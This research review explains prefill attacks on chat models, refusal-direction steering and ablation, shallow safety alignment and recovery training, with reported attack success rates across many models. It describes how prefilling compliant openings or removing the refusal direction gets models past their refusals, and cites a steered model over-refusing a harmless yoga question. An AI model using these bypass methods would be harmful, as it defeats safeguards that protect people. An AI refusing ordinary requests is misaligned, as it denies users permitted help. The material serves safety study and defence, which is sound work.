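# How deep into a response refusal signals reach, tested by steering at early and late token positions

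## Refusal, prefilled answers and steering: the background

A chat model is a language model trained to answer a user's messages. Most developers also train it to refuse some of them. If a user asks how to make a bomb, such a model replies that it cannot help, usually in the first words of its answer. If someone replaces those words with the start of a compliant answer, many models continue from there and write the harmful text they would otherwise refuse to write.

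Two explanations fit this behaviour. The model may be unable to stop once an answer is under way, or it may be able to stop at any point but have nothing to trigger this after the opening. Both predict the same harmful text, so the text alone cannot distinguish them. Researchers therefore use steering. They add a vector associated with refusal to the model's internal state at a chosen point in the answer and check whether the model stops.

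### How a chat model writes an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For any sequence of tokens it computes a probability for each possible next token. The software that runs the model picks one (the most probable, under greedy decoding), adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. If $x$ is the prompt and $y_1, y_2, \dots$ are the tokens of the answer, the probability of an answer of $T$ tokens is

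$$p(y_1,\dots,y_T \mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

Each factor depends on all the text so far, and the formula does not distinguish tokens the model chose from tokens someone else inserted.

The model receives a conversation as a single sequence of tokens, in a fixed layout called the chat template. A marker opens the user's turn, the message follows, and another marker closes it. A few tokens called the assistant header then mark the start of the model's turn, and the answer begins right after them.

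A prefill is text that someone places at the start of the model's answer and that the model then continues. The prefill depth is the number of answer tokens fixed in this way. At depth $k$, the model does not generate $y_1$ to $y_k$, where a refusal would normally begin. Anyone who runs a model on their own machine can prefill its answers, since they control the whole sequence.

Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, began the answers of several open models with "Sure, here is". On 100 harmful requests, this lowered the refusal rate from 1.00 to 0.03 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and from 1.00 to 0.15 for Phi-3-medium, which has 14 billion.

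A prefill cannot change how the model reads the request. Each position's internal state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the prefill leaves everything the model computed over the prompt unchanged. Kwon also trained a simple classifier to tell harmful from harmless requests by the state at the last prompt token. It gave the harmful requests that Qwen2.5-1.5B went on to fulfil a harm score of 0.975, compared with 0.055 for harmless requests. So the failure arises in the answer, which fits the idea of shallow safety alignment, where safety training changes the model's next-token probabilities mainly over the first few answer tokens.

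### The residual stream and the refusal direction

The models in these experiments are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector for each token position, the residual stream, and updates it at each layer. The vector is long (3,072 numbers in Llama 3.2 3B, a fairly small model). At position $i$ and layer $l$ the update has two steps:

$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big).$$

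Attention brings information from positions 1 to $i$ into position $i$. The MLP, a small neural network, then processes position $i$ alone. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at position $i$ into probabilities for the token at position $i+1$.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for refusal in these vectors by subtraction. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream at the template tokens between the end of the instruction and the start of the answer. For a given layer and position, let $\mu$ be the mean vector over the harmful instructions and $\nu$ the mean over the harmless ones. The candidate direction is

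$$r = \mu - \nu.$$

Averaging removes most of what is specific to any single request and leaves what differs between the groups. Subtracting the averages gives one candidate vector for each combination of layer and template position. Arditi and colleagues then tested the candidates on another 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions. They kept the vector that did best at suppressing refusal when removed and at causing refusal when added, provided that the model's behaviour otherwise changed little. The subtraction alone only compares harmful with harmless requests, so the name "refusal direction" depends on these tests.

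Adding the direction to a state $x$, with a strength $\alpha$, and removing it look like this:

$$x' = x + \alpha r \qquad\text{and}\qquad x' = x - \hat{r}\,(\hat{r}^{\top}x),$$

where $\hat{r}$ is $r$ scaled to length 1. The product $\hat{r}^{\top}x$ measures how far $x$ already points along the direction, and removal subtracts exactly that much.

In an invented example with two dimensions instead of thousands, let the harmful mean be $(4, 3)$ and the harmless mean $(1, -1)$. Then $r = (3, 4)$, which has length 5, and $\hat{r} = (0.6, 0.8)$. Take a state $x = (2, 1)$. Its component along the refusal direction is $0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2$. Adding $r$ at strength 1 gives $(5, 5)$, whose component is 7. Removing the direction gives $(2, 1) - 2 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, -0.6)$, whose component is 0. Adding $(-4, 3)$ instead, which also has length 5 but is perpendicular to $r$, moves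 the state just as far, to $(-2, 4)$, but leaves its component along the refusal direction at 2. A random control uses the same idea. It repeats the intervention with a random vector of equal length, which in thousands of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any given direction, to show what disturbance alone does.

### What the 2024 experiments found

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. When the researchers removed the refusal direction at every layer and token position, refusal rates dropped and the models wrote unsafe answers.

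They also built the removal into the model's weights, which is mathematically equivalent, and measured the attack success rate on 159 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. This is the share of requests for which a judge, here a classifier model, labels the output harmful.

| Model | Unmodified | Direction removed | Direction removed, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
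| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |

The Llama 2 rows may reflect those models' default system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation), which explicitly tells them to avoid harmful content. Arditi and colleagues suspect that the modified models no longer refused on their own but still followed that instruction. The modification barely reduced general ability. In the largest model of each family, scores on the knowledge test MMLU changed by at most 1.4 percentage points.

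Adding the direction had the opposite effect, making the models refuse in a test on 100 harmless instructions. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

Nearly all later work on steering refusal builds on the experiment by Arditi and colleagues, but that experiment did not test how far into a response steering matters. They added their vector at one layer and at every token position, including the tokens the model generated. The vector was therefore already present when the model chose its first word, and a model that opens with "I am unable to" will mostly go on refusing anyway. This design can't show whether adding the vector at the fiftieth or five-hundredth token had any effect. The scoring could not have shown it either, because they counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry"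 anywhere.

### What position means for steering

Adding a vector only at layer $l$ and position $t$ changes the state at $t$ from that layer upwards, and with it the probabilities for the token at $t+1$. The change also affects later positions through attention. The text up to $t$ stays the same, and so do the states at earlier positions, because attention at position $i$ covers only positions 1 to $i$.

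The effect of steering can also persist through the text the model writes. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) steered OLMo 3 7B, an open model, only at the final token of the prompt. Given a request for a drug synthesis, the model wrote "Sorry" and went on to refuse. The refusal may have continued because every later position could still attend to the altered state, or because an apology usually follows the word "Sorry". Zhu and Zhu leave this open.

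In that example there was no answer yet to contradict the push. A late injection has to compete with everything already written. For one attention head, the part of an attention layer that does the reading, the output at a later position is a weighted average,

$$o = \frac{\sum_j a_j v_j}{\sum_j a_j},$$

where $v_j$ is what position $j$ passes on and $a_j$ is the weight it receives. Steering one position changes one of the $v_j$. If that position gets a hundredth of the total weight, roughly a hundredth of the change arrives. Zhu and Zhu derive an exchange rate between the number of steered positions and the strength of steering. Adding $\lambda r$ at a set $S$ of positions has about the same effect on the head's output as adding $\beta r$ at just one of them, $j$, when

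$$\beta = \lambda\,\frac{\sum_{i \in S} a_i}{a_j}.$$

If ten steered positions have equal attention weight, steering only one of them would require ten times the strength to match their combined effect. The match is close only if the steering vector barely changes the attention weights.

Refusal vectors seem to mostly change the content that later positions receive, and hardly change where those positions attend. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) steered three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters while holding parts of the computation at their unsteered values. Freezing all the attention weights reduced the effect of steering by 8.83% on average, while freezing what the positions pass on reduced it by 64%. They steered at every position, so they did not test a single late injection, but their result gives little reason to expect that one altered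 state among hundreds would attract extra attention.

This dilution affects only later positions. At the steered position, the vector is added at full strength, but to a state that already contains information from the prompt and the answer so far. Halfway through a list of instructions, most of that information presumably favours the next instruction. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) found a similar effect when steering models away from refusal. These models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the steering worked much less often when the researchers kept the model's existing reasoning than when they left it out.

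Position also affects what counts as strong steering. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) compares four common choices of where to steer. The largest strengths used for a Gemma model were 50 at the last prompt token alone, 50 across all output tokens, 5 across all prompt tokens and 3 across every token. A strength that is mild at one position may ruin the output when applied at every position. The layer matters too. In the Gemma-2-9B experiments in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026), steering at layer 20 left the text coherent across the strengths tested, while a strength of 1.5 at layer 31 turned every output into gibberish. Gibberish should not be counted as a refusal, even though it is no longer a harmful answer.

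### Recognising harm and refusing

A vector that separates harmful from harmless requests might represent either that the request is harmful or that the model is about to decline. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguished these possibilities by examining harmful requests that the model accepts and harmless requests that it refuses. At the last token of the user's instruction, the representations of accepted harmful requests were close to those of other harmful requests. At the last template token before the answer, they were close to those of accepted harmless requests. So the earlier position seems to carry a judgement of harm, and the later one a decision about whether to refuse.

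Subtracting means at the earlier position gives a harm direction, which in Llama 2 has a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with the refusal direction (1 would mean the same direction, 0 a right angle). Adding either direction to a harmless request can make the model refuse it. To tell the two apart, Zhao and colleagues appended a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm, with instructions to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For a harmless request such as making a cake, adding the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

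That second result is weaker than it looks, because a refusal might also start with "No". The test with a harmful request is more informative. Asked about making a bomb, the model answered "Certainly", and adding the refusal direction changed this to "No", which in this set-up means that the request is harmless. The refusal direction apparently pushed the model towards a refusing word even though that word gave the wrong verdict. In a discussion with readers of the online version of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the researchers accepted much the same reading, that the direction may elicit refusal tokens directly, which is shallower than a decision to decline. If they are right, it is unclear what the direction should do in the middle of a sentence, where "Sorry" is already an unlikely word.

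The separation also depends on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *HARC* that the two directions were most alike around layer 12 and most distinct in the late layers, so an injection at a middle layer may add some of both. They also averaged the residual stream over the first 32 tokens of harmful answers obtained with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals. With two of the three jailbreaks, the harm and refusal signals were both strong while the model was writing the harmful text. The researchers conclude from these measurements that the refusal signal comes too late to change the course of the answer, but testing that interpretation would require an intervention at those positions.

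### More than one refusal direction

Later work only partly supports the claim that a single direction governs refusal. According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues showed in 2025 that families of directions, which they call concept cones, can each mediate refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including those for hate speech, requests beyond the model's abilities and questions too vague to answer. Cosine similarities between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly at right angles.

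Yet adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect. On Gemma-2-9B, at the chosen strength, the refusal rate was between 0.92 and 1.00 on prompts that deserved a refusal, and over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, was between 0.93 and 1.00. Differences between directions are hard to see when a model refuses nearly everything, but weaker steering also gave broadly the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. The wording of the refusals did vary, from talk of illegality to confusion. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* reports a related effect, in which injecting the direction for one category of request shifts the tone of the refusal.

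The directions differed in their effects when Joad and colleagues removed them. On the same model, removing a direction from a single category turned at most 14.1% of refusals of harmful prompts into non-refusals, while removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories turned 81.1%. Many directions work for adding a refusal signal, but it is unclear whether this holds in the middle of an answer, because Joad and colleagues took their directions from the prompt and steered throughout generation.

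### The question for a half-written answer

If a model has written several hundred tokens of a harmful answer and shows no sign of stopping, does restoring the refusal signal at that point make it stop?

If adding the refusal signal late in a harmful answer makes the model refuse, and adding a random vector of the same length does not, then the model can still turn the signal into a refusal at that depth. Safety training would have left this ability in place but failed to produce the signal that triggers it late in the answer. The effect of the same injection on harmless answers would still matter. If the model breaks off a cake recipe just as readily, its ability to stop does not depend on the content being harmful.

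A model may keep answering after the refusal direction is injected mid-answer for several reasons. The signal may be able to trigger refusal only near the start of an answer. The injection may also have been too weak to outweigh the text already written, or the direction, which was taken from the end of a prompt, may not represent the same thing mid-answer. And if Chua and colleagues are right that the refusal signal is already strong while the model writes, adding more of it does not restore anything that was missing.

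## Where safety training changes the answer: the first few tokens

A chat model starts out as a base model, which has only learned to continue text. Comparing the probabilities that the base and chat models give each token of a harmful answer shows where the later training changed them. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) makes this comparison for Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. It finds that the probabilities changed mostly in the first few tokens, a pattern it calls shallow safety alignment.

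### Comparing the trained model with its base model

To compare the two models on the same harmful answers, Qi and colleagues had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo answer the 330 harmful instructions in HEx-PHI, a benchmark that covers 11 kinds of misuse. They then fed each answer to both models and recorded the probabilities each model gave to the next token at every position, without having either model generate text.

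To measure how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. At position $k$ of an answer $y$ to a request $x$ it is

$$D_k=\sum_{v}\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})},$$

where the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary and $y_{<k}$ stands for the tokens before position $k$. The divergence is zero when the models agree exactly. It is large when the trained model favours tokens that the base model considers unlikely.

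Suppose there are only two possible next tokens, one that starts a refusal and one that continues the answer. At the first position, the trained model gives the refusing token a probability of 0.98 and the base model gives it 0.10. The divergence is $0.98\ln(0.98/0.10)+0.02\ln(0.02/0.90)$, or about 2.16. Fifty tokens later, the probabilities are 0.02 for the trained model and 0.01 for the base model, and the divergence is about 0.004. The trained model is still twice as likely as the base model to refuse, yet the divergence is more than 500 times smaller. A low divergence late in the answer therefore means that both models will almost certainly continue, though training may still have changed the probabilities there.

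In both model families, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. The divergence on HEx-PHI requests fell from about 1.8 at the start to about 0.5 later.

Some of this decline may have little to do with safety. A chat model probably differs most from a base model at the start of any answer, and later words are easier for both models to predict. At each position, Bach and colleagues also counted the tokens that had a higher probability under the base model than under the trained model. On harmful requests, the count fell from 45 in the first three positions to 35 from about the fifteenth token onwards. On harmless requests it fell from 30 to 25, so a smaller decline appears even when the model has nothing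 to refuse. Most of these tokens were punctuation, formatting and common words. The counts also compare the Llama 3.1 base model with a chat model from the earlier Llama 3 release, so some of the difference may come from the change of release.

### What a refusal opening does to a base model

If safety depends mostly on a response's opening words, supplying those words to a base model should make it much safer. The openings are easy to find because safety-trained models hardly vary them. On HEx-PHI, Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the Gemma chat model began 96.7% with "I am unable".

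Qi and colleagues placed such openings at the start of the base models' answers and let the models continue. GPT-4 then judged whether each output was harmful.

| Opening supplied | Harmful outputs, Llama 2 7B base | Harmful outputs, Gemma 7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

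With no supplied opening, the trained Llama model gave harmful output for 0% of the requests and the trained Gemma model for 2.1%. A five-word opening therefore made the untrained Llama model about as safe, by this measure, as the trained Gemma model.

Qi and colleagues attribute this to patterns in ordinary language. People who write "I apologize, but I cannot" seldom go on to do what they declined to do, and a base model learns this from its training text. A bare "I apologize" works less well, presumably because an apology can also lead into an answer. Safety training can therefore take a shortcut by making a refusal opening very likely and relying on the base model's existing tendency to continue the refusal. The experiment with supplied openings shows that this shortcut exists, and the divergence curves suggest that safety training relies on it.

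Fine-tuning that undoes safety training gives further evidence. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. Six gradient steps raised the attack success rate from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the probabilities of the first few tokens changed the most. The researchers then added a penalty for moving away from the model's original probabilities, strong over the first five tokens and weak after that. After the full fine-tuning run, the attack success rate was 4.6% with the penalty and 88.9% without it. Constraining the first five tokens may also have protected later ones, though, because the same weights produce every token of the answer.

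### Blocking only the first harmful token

Why a change to the opening can look like a complete solution is clear from the way the probability of an answer breaks up. Let $h$ be a harmful answer, $h_1$ its first token and $h_{>1}$ everything after that. Then

$$\pi(h\mid x)=\pi(h_1\mid x)\times\pi(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1).$$

Qi and colleagues consider the extreme case in which training sets the first factor to 0 and leaves the second at 1. The product is 0, so the model never produces this answer by itself, and testers who only send requests and read the replies would find nothing wrong. But if someone supplies $h_1$, the first factor no longer matters, and the model writes the remainder with probability 1.

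Less extreme numbers lead to the same problem. Suppose training has to make a harmful 100-token answer 1,000 times less probable. It could divide the probability of the first token by 1,000, or it could lower the probability of every token by just under 7%. Prefilling the first token removes all the protection in the first case, but in the second the other 99 tokens together are still about 930 times less probable than before training.

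Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a widely used training method, does not distinguish between these two outcomes. It trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and its loss depends on the probability of each answer as a whole, so it does not reward spreading the reduction over many tokens. Qi and colleagues therefore propose the stricter aim of keeping $\pi(h_{>k}\mid x,h_{\le k})$ low at every depth $k$, or at least up to a large one. They pursue it by training on recovery examples, in which a refusal follows the beginning of a harmful answer.

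### Why the later tokens change so little

One explanation is that the training data include very few responses that begin to comply with a harmful request and then refuse. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate written answers, and nobody naturally writes the first steps of a bomb recipe and then declines to help. In reinforcement learning, a model receives rewards for answers it has generated itself. Once it opens almost every reply to a harmful request with a refusal, it almost never generates a harmful opening that training could penalise. If such an opening has a probability of one in a thousand, a thousand attempts yield one example on average.

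This accounts for the missing examples, but not for why the model learns so little from the later words of a refusal, which are abundant in the training data. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives an explanation based on gradients, which determine how far each training example moves the weights. If the model gives the correct next token a probability $p$, the loss for that token is $-\log p$, and its gradient with respect to that token's score (before the scores become probabilities) has size $1-p$. The gradient is therefore 0.98 for a refusing first word with a probability of 0.02, but only 0.01 for a word in the middle of a stock refusal with a probability of 0.99. Because base models are already good at continuing refusals, they mostly have to learn how to begin them.

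Lyu and colleagues state this as a theorem. Its central assumption, which they call autoregressive consistency, is that in both refusals and harmful answers, after some position $t_c$, the base model gives the actual next token a probability above $1-\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is small. When one token has nearly all the probability, small changes to the weights, and therefore to the token scores, barely alter the output probabilities. They conclude that after $K$ training steps, the probabilities beyond $t_c$ are within a chosen tolerance $\delta$ of the base model's.

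Several further conditions apply. The training must use supervised fine-tuning or DPO and a fixed number of steps of plain gradient descent. The first and second derivatives that appear in the proof must stay below fixed limits throughout. Finally, the step size $\eta$ must satisfy

$$\eta\le\frac{\sqrt{\epsilon+\delta}-\sqrt{\epsilon}}{\alpha K G},$$

where $G$ is the largest size the loss gradient reaches and $\alpha$ depends on the limits on the other derivatives. A single step moves the weights by at most $\eta G$, so all $K$ steps together move them by at most $(\sqrt{\epsilon+\delta}-\sqrt{\epsilon})/\alpha$. This ceiling does not rise with the number of steps. In effect, the theorem covers training that keeps the weights close to where they started.

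It does not cover reinforcement learning, which many developers also use, or the more complex optimisers common in practice. It also does not cover recovery examples, which break the central assumption because a base model given the start of a harmful answer would not predict a refusal next.

The measured probabilities are also far from the assumed ones. Lyu and colleagues checked Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. The average probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening and then levelled off at around 0.5. They treat this as a softer version of the assumption because, as they reasonably argue, a sentence can usually continue in several equivalent ways. But if $\epsilon$ is 0.5, the proof's main bound is so loose that every probability distribution satisfies it. By the simpler calculation above, a token with a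 probability of 0.5 still produces a gradient about half as large as that of a very unlikely token, and a refusal can have hundreds of such tokens. The argument is a good reason to expect weaker learning at later positions, but it doesn't explain why there would be almost none.

Bach and colleagues propose a different cause. They argue that gradients weaken as they pass through the longer context of later tokens, while the parameters that affect early tokens receive gradients from many later terms of the loss. This is harder to accept as it stands, because a transformer uses the same weights at every position, so early tokens have no parameters of their own, and every token of a training answer contributes its own term to the loss.

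Their intervention is more informative than their explanation. They ran the base model next to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and, at each step, lowered the score of every token that the base model favoured:

$$s'(v)=s_{\text{aligned}}(v)-\alpha\,\big(s_{\text{base}}(v)-s_{\text{aligned}}(v)\big),$$

where $s(v)$ is a model's score for token $v$ and $\alpha$ here sets the strength of the penalty. This exaggerates whatever difference training made. With four-token prefills, the attack success rate fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, while the score on the knowledge test MMLU only fell from 68.0 to 66.8. The chat model's weights stayed as they were, so the information needed to avoid the harmful answer was already there in the difference between the two models. This favours the view that the ability is present but too weakly expressed. The evidence has a clear limit, however, because four tokens is still within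 the stretch where training changed the model most. A low attack success rate also leaves open whether the model refused or just wrote something harmless.

### Attack success and refusal at increasing depth

If safety alignment is shallow, prefilling a few tokens should cause most of the increase in harmful responses, and longer prefills should add little. Qi and colleagues tested this by supplying the first $k$ tokens of harmful answers and letting Llama 2 7B Chat continue.

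| Prefill depth | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 42.1% |
| 10 tokens | 51.5% |
| 20 tokens | 56.1% |
| 40 tokens | 57.0% |

Without a prefill, the rate was close to zero. A five-token prefill produced about three quarters of the rise, and going from 20 to 40 tokens made almost no difference.

More training on ordinary refusals does not seem to help. As a baseline for their own method, Lyu and colleagues trained the same Llama model further on refusals with no harmful text before them. Prefill attacks on HEx-PHI still succeeded 75.3% of the time with 25 tokens and 84.3% with 100. These rates are higher than those of Qi and colleagues, but the two set-ups differ too much to conclude that the extra training made the model more vulnerable.

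Forty or even 100 tokens is only a paragraph. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) extended the test to 2,500 tokens. The test served as a baseline for their method, which re-inserts the assistant header. They needed long harmful answers, which well-trained models rarely write, so they fine-tuned a GPT model to be misaligned. It complied with every request from four benchmarks, in answers averaging more than 3,500 tokens. They cut these answers off at various depths, let each chat model continue for 50 tokens, and counted a refusal if the continuation contained a stock phrase such as "I cannot".

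On AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the open models, including OpenAI's 2025 model gpt-oss, went from refusing nearly everything to refusing less than 10% after 25 prefilled tokens. The refusal rate of Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 Anthropic model that Zhang and colleagues regard as more deeply aligned than the others, fell below 25% at 100 tokens. At 500 tokens, Gemma 2 9B refused 0.4% of the time on AdvBench, 1.3% on HEx-PHI and never on the other two benchmarks. Beyond 500 tokens, the unmodified open models' refusal rates stayed near zero.

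Zhang and colleagues measured how often models refuse within 50 tokens, whereas Qi and colleagues report how often an attack produces output that a judge considers harmful, so the refusal rates can't be derived from the attack success rates. With 40 prefilled tokens, the judge considered 43% of the outputs from Llama 2 7B Chat not harmful, but some of these may have been off-topic or too vague to be useful rather than refusals. The 50-token window also misses refusals that come after another paragraph of the harmful answer. Immediate refusal is still a useful baseline for steering, because a model that almost never refuses within 50 tokens at a depth of 500 tokens is unlikely to start doing so by chance when someone adds a vector.

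The most recent text matters as well as distance from the start of the answer. Lyu and colleagues also inserted short harmful passages at random points in a refusal. Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 2 9B then continued with harmful text in more than 75% of cases, and a passage of ten tokens could be enough, even after many tokens of refusing. So the models tend to continue in line with the latest text, even when it contradicts the opening. This could hinder late steering, because harmful text already in the answer makes more of it likely. It could also help, because if a signal can get the model to write even a few refusing words, the same tendency may keep the refusal going.

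### Newer open models and the end of prefilling at Anthropic

Most of the models above date from 2023 and 2024. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, tested 50 open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) from six providers and found all of them vulnerable. They used 23 kinds of prefill, with five variants of each, on 179 harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

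For five of the six large recent models examined most closely, the best single kind of prefill succeeded on 74% to more than 90% of requests. When success with any of the 23 kinds counted, the rate approached 100% for nearly all the models. The rate for Qwen3-Next Thinking, the most resistant of the six, still reached 75%. Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones of the same family.

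These percentages are not comparable with the 57% that Qi and colleagues found for a single prefill, because Struppek and colleagues count a request as a success if any of up to 115 attempts works. That suits their question of what a determined attacker could obtain, but even without prefills, 115 attempts drew a harmful answer from DeepSeek-R1 to 83% of the requests. Their criterion for each attempt was strict, though, since two automated judges both had to find the output substantially helpful for causing harm.

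Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before the final answer, gave more varied results. Prefilling the reasoning of gpt-oss-120b succeeded at least once for only 25% of the requests. The model usually gave a brief explanation of why the request was not allowed, then refused. It could evidently recover from an opening it had not written, although prefills tailored to the model raised that share to 92.2%.

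Several other reasoning models wrote the harmful material in their reasoning, then often refused when the final answer began. These refusals followed a substantial amount of harmful text, but they came at a marked boundary where a new piece of writing starts, which is where models have learned to refuse. They are therefore weak evidence that the models could stop in the middle of a paragraph.

Anthropic used to let customers prefill the answers of its Claude models. According to its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), it ended this for its most capable line with Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, return an error when a customer tries to prefill an answer, and since October the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 can return one too. Without prefilling, outside researchers can no longer use the ordinary interface to draw a depth curve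 for these models. They also can't repeat the earlier curve for Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic scheduled for retirement on 15 June 2026.

Removing the prefill option prevents customers from using the attack but does not change how the model would respond to a prefill. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights but different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair describes Mythos 5 as "somewhat more vulnerable than other recent Claude models to prefill attacks". Both Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute also found in their tests that the model continues more readily when the prefilled text shows it taking misaligned actions on its own initiative. Anthropic does not consider this behavior fully novel or actively dangerous. Still, the findings suggest that greater capability and newer training had not removed the weakness by mid-2026.

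### Text the model did not write

A weakness of all these depth tests is that the tested model did not write the harmful text. Qi and colleagues used text from GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Zhang and colleagues used text from a fine-tuned GPT model. The text's style and stance toward the request may differ from anything the tested model would produce. If the model detects the difference, a refusal at depth 100 might be a reaction to text it didn't write rather than to the harm.

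Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can tell when text in their responses was inserted by someone else. They used trivial preferences, such as indie games or blockbuster games, because a model may reject harmful text for its content rather than because it was inserted. They kept only questions that a model answered the same way across seven phrasings, then inserted text arguing for the opposite choice. They measured detection (whether the model said, when asked, that the text was not its own) and resistance (whether it returned to its usual preference).

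Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of the insertions, depending on where they were, and never misidentified its own text as inserted. With stronger prompting, it detected 95% of the insertions into its reasoning. When its reasoning was tampered with, it returned to its own preference in 48.6% of cases, often without identifying the text as foreign.

Whether models recognised inserted text had little to do with whether they resisted it, with a correlation of 0.08 across eight models. When the inserted text was the start of the answer itself, Opus 4.5 recognised the text but followed it anyway in 28% of cases, and resisted the text without recognising it in 12%. A mismatch in style mainly affected whether models flagged the text, while a mismatch in preference mainly affected whether they went back to their usual answer.

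In a setting closer to safety tests, Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of prefilled transcripts in which it appeared to take misaligned actions. That figure is hard to interpret because the researchers had no genuine transcripts of the same kind for comparison. Without them, we can't rule out that the model would also disown its own bad behaviour.

A harmful prefill gives a safety-trained model both cues, so prefill tests may overstate how often a model would stop partway through a harmful answer it wrote itself, for example after a jailbreak. The effect is probably small for the open models with refusal rates near zero, since there is little to overstate, and only four of the eight models Wang and colleagues tested detected insertions better than chance. It matters more for a model such as Claude Sonnet 4, whose remaining refusals at 100 tokens could come from either cue.

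Steering experiments can avoid part of the problem by using the same prefill with and without the added vector. Because both conditions contain the foreign text, it can't by itself explain a difference between them. It could still contribute to one if the vector makes a model more likely to respond to a mismatch that otherwise wouldn't affect its output.

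## Training models to stop partway: recovery examples and backtracking

Safety-trained models rarely stop once they have started a harmful answer, and one likely reason is that their training contained almost no examples of stopping partway. If adding a small number of these examples is enough to make a model stop, it was probably already close to being able to do so. Testing the model at points in a response that the new examples did not cover helps show whether it learned to stop in general or only at the points it was trained on.

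### How recovery training works

Qi and colleagues build each recovery example from a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. They keep the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer and append the refusal. In one example, the answer to a request for bomb-making instructions gives a first step, followed by "I cannot fulfill your request" with no full stop in between.

The researchers then fine-tune the model by minimising

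$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(r\mid x,h_{\le k})\big]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y'\mid x')\big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The first term falls as the refusal becomes more probable after the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer. Those harmful tokens serve only as context. The loss never asks the model to predict them, so it does not directly teach the model to write harmful openings. The second term covers harmless instructions $x'$ from a public dataset called Alpaca. The target answers $y'$ are the ones the model itself gave before this training, which discourages it from changing its behaviour on ordinary requests. Qi and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.2, so the harmless term has four times the weight of the refusal term.

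The depth $k$ is chosen at random. Half the time it is 0, which gives an ordinary refusal from the first word. Otherwise it is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 100. The safety data contain 256 triplets, so a particular nonzero depth, such as 40, comes up about once on average in one pass through them. A model that had to learn each nonzero depth separately would have very few examples of each.

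Qi and colleagues applied this training to Llama 2 7B Chat, which Meta had already safety-trained. They would have preferred to include the recovery examples from the start, but Meta's training process is not public.

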